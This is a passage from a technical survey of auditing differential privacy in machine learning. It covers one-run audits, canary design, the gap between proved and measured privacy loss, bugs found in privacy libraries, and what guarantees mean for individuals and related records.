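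*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) analyses the best that one-run audits can achieve and identifies this interference between records as the key barrier. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) uses communication theory to work out when a single run is enough. It treats each coin flip as one bit of a message, training as a noisy channel, and the auditor as a receiver who tries to read the message from the model.

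An auditor can avoid interference by having each canary affect a different part of the output. If the clinic published 100 separate noisy sums and each canary contributed to only one of them, every guess could be right 69% of the time. Dirac gradients do this for a neural network, because each canary can affect a different weight. An auditor who can insert only ordinary records can't guarantee that the canaries' effects will stay separate.

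### Using the scores instead of the guesses

Turning each score into a guess discards information, since a canary that scores far above the threshold counts the same as one just over it. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores directly. At each step of DP-SGD, the auditor measures how far the noisy gradient extends in a canary's direction. The canary's score is the sum of these measurements over all T steps, divided by √T.

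If the canary is absent, the score contains only noise. If it is present, the canary also contributes its full clipped gradient, of length C, to each step whose batch includes it. With a sampling probability of q per step and noise of standard deviation s, the two distributions are

without the canary: mean 0, variance s²

with the canary: mean √T · q · C, variance s² + q(1 − q)C².

The first distribution is exactly normal, and the second is very nearly normal when there are many steps. In the main experiment, T was 2,500, q was 0.0819, C was 1 and s was 2.62. The means are therefore 4.1 apart, or about 1.56 standard deviations. An auditor who knew both distributions exactly would calculate an ε of about 7.5 at δ = 10^-5. In practice, the auditor estimates the two means and two standard deviations from the canaries, finds all the combinations that fit the data at 95% confidence, and reports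 the smallest ε among them. This avoids the selection bias that comes from choosing a threshold.

The experiment used an image classifier with a proven ε of 8 and 5,000 canaries, which lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. Dorseuil and colleagues audited the same type of model with the two older methods, so the results can go side by side:

| One-run method | Best number of guesses, no correction | Best valid bound in Dorseuil and colleagues' audit | Agrawal and colleagues' comparison |
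|---|---|---|---|
| Steinke and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | – | – | 6.7 |

The last column includes a Bonferroni correction for the older methods, so the comparison is reasonably fair. With 100 canaries, the new method gave a higher bound than the others did with nearly 2,500. Across the proven values of ε that Agrawal and colleagues tested, its lower bound was between 63% and 84% of ε.

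These gains require strong assumptions. The auditor must see the noisy gradient at every step, and each canary must contribute a gradient of exactly the clipping length, so in practice the auditor inserts Dirac gradients. Ordinary training records must contribute nothing in the canaries' directions. Agrawal and colleagues checked this last assumption by comparing the scores of absent canaries with pure noise, and found no visible difference except in the extreme tails, where they had few scores.

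The scores must also be Gaussian far into the tails, because δ = 10^-5 concerns events too rare to observe with 5,000 canaries. For correctly implemented DP-SGD, the paper's calculations suggest that the error from this approximation is much smaller than δ. An auditor who suspects a programming error can't assume this. Agrawal and colleagues argue that common mistakes, such as adding too little noise, change the scores' means and variances but leave them Gaussian. A less common mistake might make the scores non-Gaussian, and the stated confidence would then no longer hold.

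The 95% confidence level in the headline result is approximate because it comes from a bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores to estimate their uncertainty. A bootstrap is guaranteed to reach the stated confidence only as the number of canaries grows. Agrawal and colleagues also describe a simpler method with a guarantee for any number of Gaussian scores, but it gives lower values of ε.

### Designing canaries that don't interfere

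An auditor who can't insert gradients or watch the training steps has to rely on better records. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) design sets of these records, called canaries, for this situation. Including a good canary in the training data changes its own score a lot and barely changes the scores of the other canaries.

Their method, IBIS, first uses influence functions to search the training set for records with these properties. It then adjusts the images step by step to make them easier to detect, with a penalty that pushes the canaries' internal representations in the network towards being perpendicular to one another. The idea comes from linear regression, where adding one canary doesn't change the loss on another if their inputs are perpendicular in a suitable sense. The last layer of a neural network is also a linear model of the representations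 that reach it, so the same should be approximately true there.

Dagréou and colleagues tested 1,000 canaries on a classifier of small photographs. The attack used only each canary's loss on the finished model, with a false positive rate of 5%:

| Canaries | Share of included canaries detected |
|---|---|
| Random photographs | 5% |
| Photographs with the wrong label | 22% |
| Metagradient method, from earlier in 2026 | 15% |
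| IBIS | 31% |

Random photographs could be detected no better than by guessing. Much of the improvement came from the penalty. Strengthening it cut the measured interference by a factor of about ten and raised the detection rate from 11% to 31%. IBIS took 1.2 hours to design the canaries, compared with a reported 96 to 120 hours for the metagradient method. An auditor who spends days designing canaries loses much of the time saved by training only once.

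Changing only the labels is still a strong alternative and takes almost no extra computation. On a similar dataset with 100 categories instead of ten, it detected 33% of the canaries, while IBIS detected 35%. The higher detection rates also did not clearly improve the bounds on ε. When Dagréou and colleagues audited models trained with differential privacy, IBIS and the metagradient canaries gave comparable results. One-run audits that see only the finished model still give weaker lower bounds on ε than audits that train many models, and it is unclear whether better canaries can make them as strong.

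## Explaining the gap between the proved and the measured value

If a developer proves an ε of 8 and an audit measures 1, both numbers can be correct. The audit gives a lower bound, so the true ε could be anywhere from 1 to 8. The auditor may have used a weak attack, seen less than the proof lets an attacker see, tested on data that are easy to protect, or trained too few models. The proof may also be loose, meaning the true ε is well below 8 even in the worst case.

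All of this can happen with the clinic's noisy sum, which has a proved ε of 4.4 at δ = 10^-5. Suppose an auditor uses the Gaussian conversion and reports a lower bound of about 1.

| Explanation | What might have happened | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | The auditor read the published figure off a small chart, with a typical error of 3 | Use the exact figure |
| Less access | The auditor didn't know the other 99 patients' values | Supply those values |
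| Benign data | The canary had a value of only 0.3 | Use a canary with a value of 1 |
| Too few samples | The auditor compared only 50 sums from each world | Generate more sums |
| Loose proof | The proof allows values up to 1, but the clinic's form accepts nothing above 0.3 | Prove a tighter limit |

If the proof is accurate, correcting the real fault in the audit brings the measured bound close to 4.4. If the bound stays near 1 whatever the auditor changes, the proof may be loose, or the auditor may not have thought of the right attack. Failed attacks therefore can't establish that a proof is loose; that requires a better proof.

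### Testing the cheap explanations first

An auditor can check the sample size without training more models by calculating what the audit would have reported if the attack had made no errors. Dorseuil and colleagues reran the 2020 audit by Jagielski and colleagues on a small network that sorts clothing into two classes. The proved ε was 8, and the original method gave a bound of 0.94. The audit used 1,000 models in each world, half of them to choose a threshold, and inserted four copies of the canary.

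If a perfect attack made no errors on 500 models per world, the upper limit on each error rate would be 1.05% at 99% confidence. The direct route would then give ln(0.9895/0.0105), or about 4.5, which is 1.14 after dividing by four for the four copies. Since this audit could not have produced a value above 1.14, the measured value of 0.94 is almost no evidence that the proved value of 8 is loose.

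An auditor can check the attack itself by running it on a procedure that must leak. Nasr and colleagues did this with an attack that uses only the finished model's loss on a blank or mislabelled photograph. They trained 1,000 models with the photograph and 1,000 without it, clipping the gradients but adding no noise. They measured an ε between 23 and 41, depending on the clipping limit, out of a possible maximum of 44. When they added enough noise for a proved ε of 8, they measured only about 1.6 with a similar attack. The attack can therefore detect a large leak, but it might still miss a moderate one.

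Giving the attacker more access raised the measured bound considerably. On the same type of network, with the same proved ε of 8, an attacker who saw every step and inserted gradients measured about 7.1. Nasr and colleagues then tried an attacker who saw every step but could insert only photographs. For this network, the measured bounds were still nearly equal to the proved values when those were below 10, so inserting gradients made little difference. They caution that the low final-model result may partly reflect the random sampling of batches, which makes the usual calculation less accurate. Repeating the final-model audit with every record in every batch would separate the effect of random sampling from that of limited access.

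The choice of canary can matter just as much. Modi and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits coloured red or blue, where each class had a common colour and a rare one. A canary in its class's rare colour gave a measured ε of 1.15, and one in the common colour gave 0.04. An auditor who tried only the second canary would have concluded that the model leaked almost nothing. The data mattered much less when the auditor could insert gradients and see every training step. In that setting, Nasr and colleagues measured an ε between 5.8 and 7.1, against a proved ε of 8, on four combinations of dataset and network, one of which used images of random pixels.

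### Results from four audits

Two later audits tried to close the gap for an attacker who sees only the finished model. The proof for DP-SGD holds whatever weights training starts from, so an auditor can choose them. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) picked starting weights that make the canary easy to detect. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2025) let the attacker insert a gradient at every step but see only the starting and final weights.

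Dorseuil and colleagues reran each of the four audits 16 times. The table shows the average bounds from these reruns, which differ from the bounds in the original papers.

| Audit | What the attacker inserts | What the attacker sees | Proved ε | Original method | Best valid method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Four copies of a record | Loss on the final model | 8 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
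| Nasr and colleagues | A gradient at every step | Every step | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | One record, with chosen starting weights | Loss on the final model | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |
| Cebere, Bellet and Papernot | A gradient at every step | Starting and final weights | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 |

The values in the last column are free of the selection bias described in the previous section, but the valid methods used to compute them are conservative and may understate the privacy loss the attacks revealed. Only Jagielski and colleagues' bound rises, because their method was already valid and K-fold makes better use of the same models.

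A measured bound of 8.06 against a proved ε of 10 shows that an attacker who sees only the finished model can sometimes detect nearly all the privacy loss the proof allows. Restricted access therefore can't be a general explanation for low results like the 1.6. But the rerun of Annamalai and De Cristofaro's audit is a favourable case, because it trained only the last layer of a network, for 20 steps, and used all the records in every step. In their original experiments, also at a proved ε of 10, they measured 6.95 with 1,000 photographs and 4.96 with the full dataset, so the gap widens when there are more ordinary records.

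The corrected value of 5.38 for an attacker who sees every step leaves about a third of the proved value unexplained. A loose proof is the least likely reason, because Nasr and colleagues measured a loss that matched the accountant's value on a worst-case dataset (see the previous section). Conservative statistics and a limited number of observations are more likely causes. Even with the original method, the bound varied between reruns with a standard deviation of 1.0, so a single audit could easily give 6 or 8.

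The audits are much less informative about strong guarantees. At a proved ε of 1, the best valid bound was 0.04 for Nasr and colleagues' audit, 0.16 for Annamalai and De Cristofaro's, and 0.49 for Cebere, Bellet and Papernot's. A proved ε of 1 corresponds to a μ of only 0.27, and telling such similar distributions apart with 95% confidence takes far more observations.

### When only the final model is released

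The privacy accountant for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the weights after every step. Most developers publish only the final weights, so the proved value may overstate what an attacker can learn from them. Whether it does depends on how long a record's effect on the weights lasts.

Suppose a model has a single weight, and each training step adds noise to it with a standard deviation of 10. If the target's record is in the training data, each step also adds 1. An attacker who sees all T steps can average them and get μ = √T/10. An attacker who sees only the final weight observes a total shift of T and total noise with a standard deviation of 10√T, so μ is again √T/10, and hiding the intermediate steps doesn't reduce the privacy loss.

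Now suppose that each step first multiplies the weight by a factor a below 1, as happens when training keeps pulling the weight back towards a single best value. Old contributions fade, and so does old noise. The final shift is 1 + a + a² + …, which approaches 1/(1 − a). The variance of the noise approaches 100/(1 − a²). Dividing the shift by the standard deviation gives

μ → √((1 + a)/(1 − a)) / 10,

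which doesn't depend on the number of steps.

| Steps | μ if every step is visible | μ from the final weight, no fading | μ from the final weight, 10% fading per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| 2,500 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.44 |

Modi and colleagues cite two theoretical papers from 2022 that prove a plateau of this kind for noisy gradient descent. Ye and Shokri's result applies when the training loss is smooth and strongly convex, like a bowl that curves upwards everywhere. Altschuler and Talwar allow the bowl to have flat parts, provided the weights stay within a bounded region. Logistic regression can meet such conditions, but deep neural networks don't because their loss has many valleys.

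For neural networks, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot found little sign of a plateau. Their attacker inserts a gradient that pushes a single weight at every step, then checks how far that weight has moved by the end of training. If nothing moves the weight back, the gradient's effect doesn't fade, and the attacker learns as much from the final weights as from the whole log. At a proved ε of 24, the best valid bound in the rerun was 18.9. Annamalai's *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a non-convex loss for which hiding the steps gives no extra privacy, so no theorem can guarantee a reduction for every neural network.

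However, an ordinary record can't change one weight by the maximum amount at every step, because its gradient changes direction during training and usually shrinks as the model learns to fit it. When Nasr and colleagues inserted photographs instead of gradients, the first 250 steps gave a higher bound on privacy loss than all 2,500 steps. An ordinary record may therefore be much harder to detect in the final model, but nobody has proved this for deep networks.

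The high bound from Annamalai and De Cristofaro's audit is consistent with the theory, even though the last layer they trained has a convex loss. A plateau only helps once training has run long enough for old contributions to fade. If contributions fade by 1% per step, the final weight after 20 steps still gives 99.8% of the μ available from the full log. A developer who trains a convex model for thousands of steps may be able to prove a smaller ε by withholding the intermediate weights. For a deep network, the developer should report the accountant's value.

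### Lowering the measured value by removing outliers

Modi and colleagues propose aiming to reduce the measured ε as well as the proved one. Canaries are usually outliers, so their method drops outliers during training. After each pass through the data, it ranks the records in each class by the largest entry in their gradients and excludes the top few from the rest of training. In the main experiments, it dropped five images per class after each of 100 passes, which removed 8% of a set of handwritten digits and 10% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

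Choosing which records to drop by looking at the data would normally use some of the privacy budget. Here it uses none of it, because each score depends only on the record and the current model, which already contains noise. Suppose one dataset has records with scores 9, 7, 4 and 2, and its neighbour lacks the 9. Dropping the top record from each leaves 7, 4 and 2 in one and 4 and 2 in the other. The datasets still differ by one record, so the accountant's bound for the next step still applies. If the scores depended on an average over the dataset, adding one record could change all of them, and this argument would fail.

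With a proved ε of 10, the filter lowered the measured value for every type of canary in the main comparison:

| Canary | Photographs, no filter | Photographs, filter | Digits, no filter | Digits, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image built from the direction in which the data vary least | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

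In the experiment where the measured ε fell from 2.93 to 0, test accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 70.9%. The largest drop in any experiment was 4.6 percentage points, on shopping records. Modi and colleagues chose the best threshold on the same scores and used the Gaussian conversion. Both choices tend to raise the bound, so cautious measurement does not explain the filter's low measured ε.

The privacy loss can still be above zero when the measured value is 0. With 200 models in each world, an attack with error rates of 44% would also typically give a bound of 0, though it corresponds to a μ of about 0.3, or an ε slightly above 1. The filter can also move the difference to another record. In the example with four scores, the model trained with the 9 keeps the 7, while the other model loses it. An attack that tests only for the 9 would find nothing, but one that tests for the 7 might detect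 the difference. Modi and colleagues looked for this effect and found no other record as exposed as the canary had been without the filter.

#### An attack designed around the filter

A stronger attacker who can insert gradients and knows the filter's settings can make the filter cause leakage. Modi and colleagues inserted 500 gradients that each push a weight by 1 in one direction and 600 that each push it by 5/6 in the other. Each set adds up to 500, so the two cancel out. The filter removes the 500 larger gradients and leaves the 600 smaller ones with nothing to cancel them. The measured loss for the whole group rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it.

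These figures are for 1,100 inserted gradients together, so they don't contradict a proved ε of 10 for one record. The 27.26 is also about the highest value an audit of this size can produce, because a perfect attack on 200 models per world gives almost exactly that. The real increase may therefore have been larger.

Modi and colleagues argue that a developer can rule this attack out by computing all the gradients and keeping the intermediate models secret. They tried to reproduce it with ordinary training inputs but failed because they couldn't control the size of the gradients throughout training. They also tried to design an image that the filter would keep, but in their best attempt the filter dropped it after about 17 of the 100 passes on average.

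A sceptic would say the filter removes the kind of record auditors plant but does not improve the worst case. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives a general reason for caution. Defences without a proof often look good because researchers average over all records, which hides the most exposed ones, and use attacks that ignore how the defence works. One such defence, HAMP, disguises the model's confidence but not its chosen label. An attack gets around it by checking only whether the label stays correct when the image is shifted or flipped.

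In reply, Modi and colleagues ran this attack on mislabelled photographs, which are among the records most at risk. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 28.5% of members under HAMP and 0.95% under their filter. They accept that the measured ε is a "moving target" and not a guarantee. They think a low value means either that the true loss is smaller than theory predicts or that auditors need better tests.

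The reply is convincing for the tested records, and the filter is a reasonable addition to DP-SGD because it leaves the proved ε unchanged. The developer can say that a particular set of attacks found almost nothing, but can still guarantee only an ε of 10. The low measurements would be more persuasive with more searches for records that the filter keeps but the model still exposes.

The filter also affects some groups more than others. In the coloured-digit experiment, when only 0.5% of each class had the rare colour, the filter removed all of those images and about 1% of the rest. When the share was 25%, it removed 3–4% of the rare-colour images and about 1% of the others. Removing a small group's records protects those records, but it can make the model less accurate for that group.

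### When the measured value is above the claim

A valid lower bound above the claimed ε is evidence that the claim is wrong. Before looking for a bug, the auditor should rule out the statistical problems from the previous section, such as selection bias or a Gaussian curve that doesn't fit the procedure. If the bound still exceeds the claimed ε with newly trained models and a threshold fixed in advance, then probably the code has a bug, the proof has an error, or the proof covers a different procedure from the one the code runs.

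Nasr and colleagues tested how well audits detect programming errors by planting three in a program with a claimed ε of 1.27. They audited single training steps, using either the direct route or the Gaussian trade-off curve.

| Planted error | Direct route | Trade-off curve |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping the average gradient instead of each record's gradient | Found, with a bound below 10 | Found, with a bound above 35 |
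| Drawing the noise from only 100 possible random seeds | Missed | Found |
| Adding too little noise | Missed even at a true ε of 2.17 | Found at a true ε of 1.57 |

The seed error is realistic, since an official example program for JAX, a machine-learning library, once reused a random seed in a similar way. The audit would probably miss an error in how the program samples its batches, because the audit inserts the canary into every step.

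A stated ε can be wrong even when the code works as the developer intended, because training may use a different sampling method from the one the ε assumes. In the fourth section, an attack's lower bound exceeded the stated ε because the model trained on shuffled data while the stated ε assumed Poisson sampling. To confirm this kind of cause, an auditor can train again with Poisson sampling and repeat the attack. If the bound falls below the stated ε, the mismatch was responsible.

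An attack can reveal that something is wrong without showing where. The tool in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) checks the steps within a program. It runs the program on a dataset and records the output of each step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset and forces those steps to return the recorded outputs. Code outside the noise steps should now behave identically, so a difference means that private data have leaked into it. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noise step differ between the two runs by more than the limit the program sets for one person's effect. If a program doubles a count before adding noise but keeps this limit at 1, datasets of three and four people give inputs of 6 and 8, which differ by 2, and the tool reports the error.

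The team checked 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations, including these:

- **SmartNoise** limited extreme values in a copy of the data, then calculated its covariances from the original. One outlier could therefore change the result by far more than the noise was meant to hide.
- **Synthcity** used a formula that could set the amount of noise to zero.
- **MOSTLY AI** ran two private calculations on the same column and counted the cost of only one, so the real ε could be twice the reported one.
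- **Opacus**, a popular library for DP-SGD, used the exact number of training records to scale its updates. Under the add-or-remove definition that number is private, although the leak matters mainly for small datasets.

Many libraries mishandled infinite values and "not a number" entries. Checking whether a "not a number" entry is above the limit returns false, so the program may let it through. Of the libraries tested this way, only Google's handled these inputs correctly every time.

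A mistake in a formula in SmartNoise's SQL tool made its privacy accountant report a larger ε than necessary, so users got more privacy than the tool claimed. To an auditor, this error would look like a loose proof. Anyone who finds a large gap should therefore recalculate the proved value with a second accountant, which takes minutes, before looking for better attacks.

Cebere and colleagues stopped checking each implementation at the first bug, so there may be more, and they stress that finding no bugs doesn't prove a program correct. A measured ε below the claimed value doesn't prove it either. If the clinic accidentally halves its noise, the true μ is 2 and the true ε is about 10. An auditor whose canary has a value of 0.5 would measure a μ of at most 1 and an ε of at most 4.4, which is the ε the clinic claims.

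## What a small loss does and does not promise a person

Suppose a hospital trains its pneumonia model with a proved ε of 0.1 for each X-ray. An observer who tries to tell whether the model trained on a particular X-ray will be right at most 52.5% of the time. The patient may still have reason to worry, because the model could reveal something about them that it learned from other people or from their other records. They may also care more about what the data show than about whether they were in the data.

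### Inferences that don't depend on a person's own record

Alice, the smoker in the first section, loses something when a study links smoking to lung disease, even if she took no part in it. Some researchers think a privacy guarantee should limit such losses, so they ask how much an observer learns about a person from the output. Many of them have concluded that differential privacy works only if the records are statistically independent, or if the observer already knows every record but one. The inventors of differential privacy ask whether contributing their data makes people worse off, and see no need for either assumption.

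Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, trace this dispute to the difference between causation and correlation. The effect of Alice's record is how the output probabilities change if someone edits that record just before the program runs, leaving Alice herself and everyone else's records alone. Under ε-differential privacy, the edit can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. Medical researchers call this kind of ratio a relative risk. The limit describes what the program does with its inputs, so it holds however closely the people in the data resemble each other. The output may still be strongly correlated with facts about Alice, as long as her record isn't the cause.

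Kasiviswanathan and Smith, whose work Tschantz and colleagues discuss, proved that differential privacy limits how much including a person's data can change an observer's conclusions, whatever the observer believed beforehand.

Tschantz and colleagues also discuss a neural network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If its makers had used differential privacy, each participant would know that their photograph had made little difference to the model. But anyone could still apply the model to a photograph of someone who never took part. A person who feared this would gain almost nothing by staying out of the study. To prevent it, they would have to persuade other people to stay out too.

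The causal reply is correct, but it applies only to one person's decision about whether to participate. Whether anyone should build the model is for the participants as a group, or a regulator, to decide, and ε has no bearing on that decision. A small ε might even make such a model easier to build, because each person has less reason to refuse. Tschantz and colleagues leave open whether to call this collective concern privacy or something else.

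### When two people share a fact

The causal reading is more complicated when people in the same dataset are related. In an example that Tschantz and colleagues adapt from Kifer and Machanavajjhala, Ada and her son Byron are thinking of joining a survey about a genetic disease. Editing Ada's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. But if Ada's genes had been different, Byron's might have been too, which could have changed both their records, so the limit on the effect of Ada's genes is a factor of e^(2ε).

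Suppose each patient's value in the clinic's noisy sum is 1 if they carry the disease and 0 if they don't, and that Ada and Byron always have the same status. An observer knows everyone else's values and considers it equally likely that both or neither are carriers. The two records together shift the sum by 2, so μ is 2, and the observer can guess Ada's status correctly 84.1% of the time. If the data included Ada's record but not Byron's, this would fall to 69.1%. It would also be 69.1% if Ada withdrew and Byron's record remained.

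A second observer who also knows Byron's value already knows Ada's status, so he learns nothing about it from the sum. The less informed observer learns more from the release, even though researchers usually call the better-informed one the stronger adversary. Tschantz and colleagues cite a distinction by the computer scientist Frank McSherry between secrets "from you" and secrets "about you". Differential privacy protects the data Ada hands over, but it sets a weaker limit on what an observer can learn about her from facts that other people's data also contain.

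In a social network, it can be hard to decide what counts as a person's data. Suppose Bob joins a network and introduces two friends, who then connect with each other. Removing Bob's account and his connections leaves the link between his friends in place, although it exists only because he joined. Tschantz and colleagues suggest comparing the real network with a model of how it would have grown without him. That comparison would match what Bob probably means by "without me", but it depends on an accurate model of how people make friends.

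### Two copies of the same record

When a dataset contains duplicates of a record, the measured privacy loss for one copy can be close to zero even if anyone can read the record's contents. Suppose a hospital's program publishes every distinct record in its database, and a clerk has entered one patient's record twice. Removing one copy doesn't change the output, so the privacy loss for that copy in that dataset is zero.

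The same thing happens in the Gaussian-process example from the fifth section, which measured leakage with LOOD, the distance between predictions made with and without a record. We can extend that example by removing both copies at once:

| Comparison | LOOD |
|---|---|
| One copy or none | 8.3 |
| Two copies or one | 0.15 |
| Two copies or none | 18.0 |

Because the record appears twice, its contents influence the model more than a single copy would. But an auditor who removed only one of the two copies would report 0.15 and might conclude that the model had barely learned the record.

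This mistake doesn't arise with differential privacy, which covers every dataset, including one where the record appears only once. The hospital's publishing program therefore has no finite ε. It does arise when the loss is measured on a particular dataset, such as by retraining without one record. Before retraining, auditors should search for duplicates and near-duplicates and remove them together.

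Removing several records at once can also expose their contents. In their LOOD work, Ye and colleagues removed three photographs together and searched for the inputs whose predictions changed most. Some searches recovered recognisable versions of all three. As with the single photographs in the fifth section, the attacker needed the predictions of models trained with and without the removed images.

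### Counting all of a person's records together

A guarantee for one record also gives a weaker guarantee for a group of k records. If the records are removed one at a time, each removal produces a neighbouring dataset and can change a probability by at most a factor of e^ε, so removing all k can change it by at most a factor of e^(kε). If δ is above zero, it also grows, to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

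This group privacy guarantee is useful for small groups but soon becomes worthless as they grow. With an ε of 0.1 per record and δ = 0, the cap on an observer's accuracy is 52.5% for a person with one record, 59.9% for four records, 73.1% for ten, and 99.995% for a hundred.

A developer can avoid this growth by treating all of a person's records as one unit. If a patient can visit the clinic four times, their values can shift the sum by up to 4, so the clinic can either add four times as much noise or limit each patient's total contribution to 1. In DP-SGD, the program can combine all of a patient's gradients before clipping them. An ε of 1 for each X-ray caps accuracy at 98.2% for a patient with four X-rays, while an ε of 1 for the whole patient keeps the cap at 73.1%. This protection requires more noise or a model that learns less from frequent patients. An audit of a patient-level claim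 should add or remove all of a test patient's records.

This only works if the developer knows which records belong to whom. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, point out that a person's sensitive details can appear in many documents on the open internet. Developers of language models may therefore have to protect each document instead, and the guarantee then describes the risk to a document rather than to a person. Protecting each patient also doesn't cover Ada and Byron together, because they are two people. The unit could be a family, but cousins share genes too, and every larger unit requires more noise or leaves less for the model to learn. If the guarantee hid the whole population's data, there would be nothing left to publish.

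### Training data from a single source

Records can also depend on each other because they come from the same place. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) proposes a version of the guessing game for this situation. The challenger picks one of several hospitals at random and trains a model on its patients. The adversary then receives a patient's record, either from the training set or from a different hospital. Without the model, the adversary can't do better than chance, because any of the hospitals could have supplied the training data. This makes the game fairer than comparisons in which the records alone reveal the answer.

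But an observer can still win this game every time against a model with a very small ε. Suppose patients' values average 0.2 at one hospital and 0.8 at another, and one of the hospitals publishes the sum for 1,000 patients, with added noise of standard deviation 10. For a single patient, μ is at most 0.1, so an observer can guess whether that patient's record was included with at most 52% accuracy. But the expected sums, 200 and 800, are 60 standard deviations of the noise apart, so the observer knows which hospital published the figure, and in the game that is enough to identify every member.

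Humphries and colleagues tested standard attacks on small neural networks trained with differential privacy. In one experiment, they used a clustering algorithm to divide US census records into two dissimilar groups, then took 10,000 members from one and 10,000 non-members from the other. The attacks did much better than on randomly divided data, and dependencies of this kind sometimes allowed perfect membership inference despite the private training. The clusters are an artificial extreme, but the attacks also typically improved as the team increased the gender or education bias in the groups used to train models.

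The usual bounds on an adversary's success assume that records are drawn independently, so they fail when records are dependent. In the most extreme case, where all n training records are identical, group privacy allows a likelihood ratio as high as e^(nε). With 10,000 records and an ε of only 0.01, that is e^100. Humphries and colleagues stress that this does not break differential privacy, which limits only the effect of one record.

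In this game, the adversary mostly learns where the data came from. A model retrained without the patient's record would reveal this just as clearly, so it doesn't count as privacy loss from that record. But it can still hurt the patient. If the hospital treats only people with HIV, an observer who has only someone's medical measurements, and doesn't know they are a patient there, might use the model to work out their diagnosis. A developer should therefore consider separately whether the source of the data is sensitive.

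### From membership to the contents of a record

For many people, membership in the training data is no secret. A patient's colleagues may know which hospital treated the patient but not what the doctors found. A guarantee about membership still helps protect those findings, because anyone who could reconstruct a record from a model could also test for membership by checking whether the reconstruction matches the record.

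Kulynych and colleagues turn this connection into a formula. They assume an observer who knows all the other records and has some prior idea of what the target's record might contain. The attack could be an attempt to guess one attribute or reconstruct the whole record. It could also be an attempt to single the person out, which means finding a description that fits only them. The baseline b is the highest success rate the observer could reach without the output. If f is the trade-off curve from the second section, then

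success rate ≤ 1 − f(b).

The proof has three steps:

1. If training leaves out the target's record, the output contains no new information about it for this observer. Any attack then succeeds with probability at most b.
2. For each possible record, some set of outputs would lead the attack to the right answer. The trade-off curve limits how much more likely that set can become when the record is in the data.
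3. The possible records may differ in how easy they are to guess. Because the trade-off curve is convex, averaging over them can't push the success rate above 1 − f(b).

Suppose the clinic's values measure the severity of a disease on a scale of ten evenly spaced steps from 0 to 1, all equally likely for the target. The observer's baseline is 10%. For the clinic's μ of 1, the bound is

1 − G₁(0.1) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.1) + 1) = 38.9%.

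This is the same calculation as for a true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%. The best attack on the noisy sum guesses the step nearest to the observed value and is right only 14.0% of the time. The bound is loose because it has to cover every procedure with this trade-off curve and every kind of secret. Calculating it from the single pair ε = 4.4 and δ = 10^-5 would give a far looser bound of 98.9%.

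The table shows how the bound depends on the baseline.

| What the observer tries to guess | Baseline | Limit at μ = 0.5 | Limit at μ = 1 | Limit at μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An even yes-or-no question | 50% | 69.1% | 84.1% | 99.9% |
| One of ten equally likely steps | 10% | 21.7% | 38.9% | 95.7% |
| A random four-digit code | 0.01% | 0.064% | 0.33% | 23.6% |
| A random nine-digit number | 1 in a billion | 1 in 52 million | 1 in 3.4 million | 0.14% |

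The guarantee is strong for secrets that are hard to guess and weak for yes-or-no facts. Even at μ = 3, an attacker would rarely recover a random nine-digit number. But this holds only if the number appears in a single record. If it appears in ten records and μ is 1 for each, the combined μ can be as high as 10, and the upper limit on the attacker's chance of recovering the number rises above 99.99%.

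#### Tighter limits for the US census

The formula is most useful when the older conversions from ε are uninformative. For the state-level tables of the 2020 US census, ε is 10.6 at δ = 10^-10. Kulynych and colleagues compare three upper bounds on how far these tables can raise an attacker's success rate above the baseline. The standard accuracy bound, from Salem and colleagues, is more than 99 percentage points. A method based on Rényi divergence, introduced by Balle, Cherubin and Hayes in 2022, gives 73 points. The new formula gives 52 points at the worst possible baseline, and less at others.

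The new formula also lets a developer use less noise for the same limit on risk. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, to recognise whether a text is positive or negative. They required that no reconstruction attack gain more than 15 percentage points over its baseline. The Rényi method required so much noise that the model's accuracy fell to 52%. With the new formula, the model reached 70% under the same requirement.

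#### Where the limit is too weak or misleading

A limit on how far an attack's accuracy can rise above the baseline can be falsely reassuring when the secret is rare. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, an observer who always guesses "healthy" is right 99.99% of the time, so even an attack that identified every sick person would improve on this by only 0.01 percentage points. For rare conditions, it is better to calculate the odds for one person. If the clinic's value is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the others, a noisy sum four units above the total of the other patients' values multiplies the target's odds of disease by 33. This raises the target's probability of having it from 0.01% to 0.33%, which is a large relative change but still a small risk.

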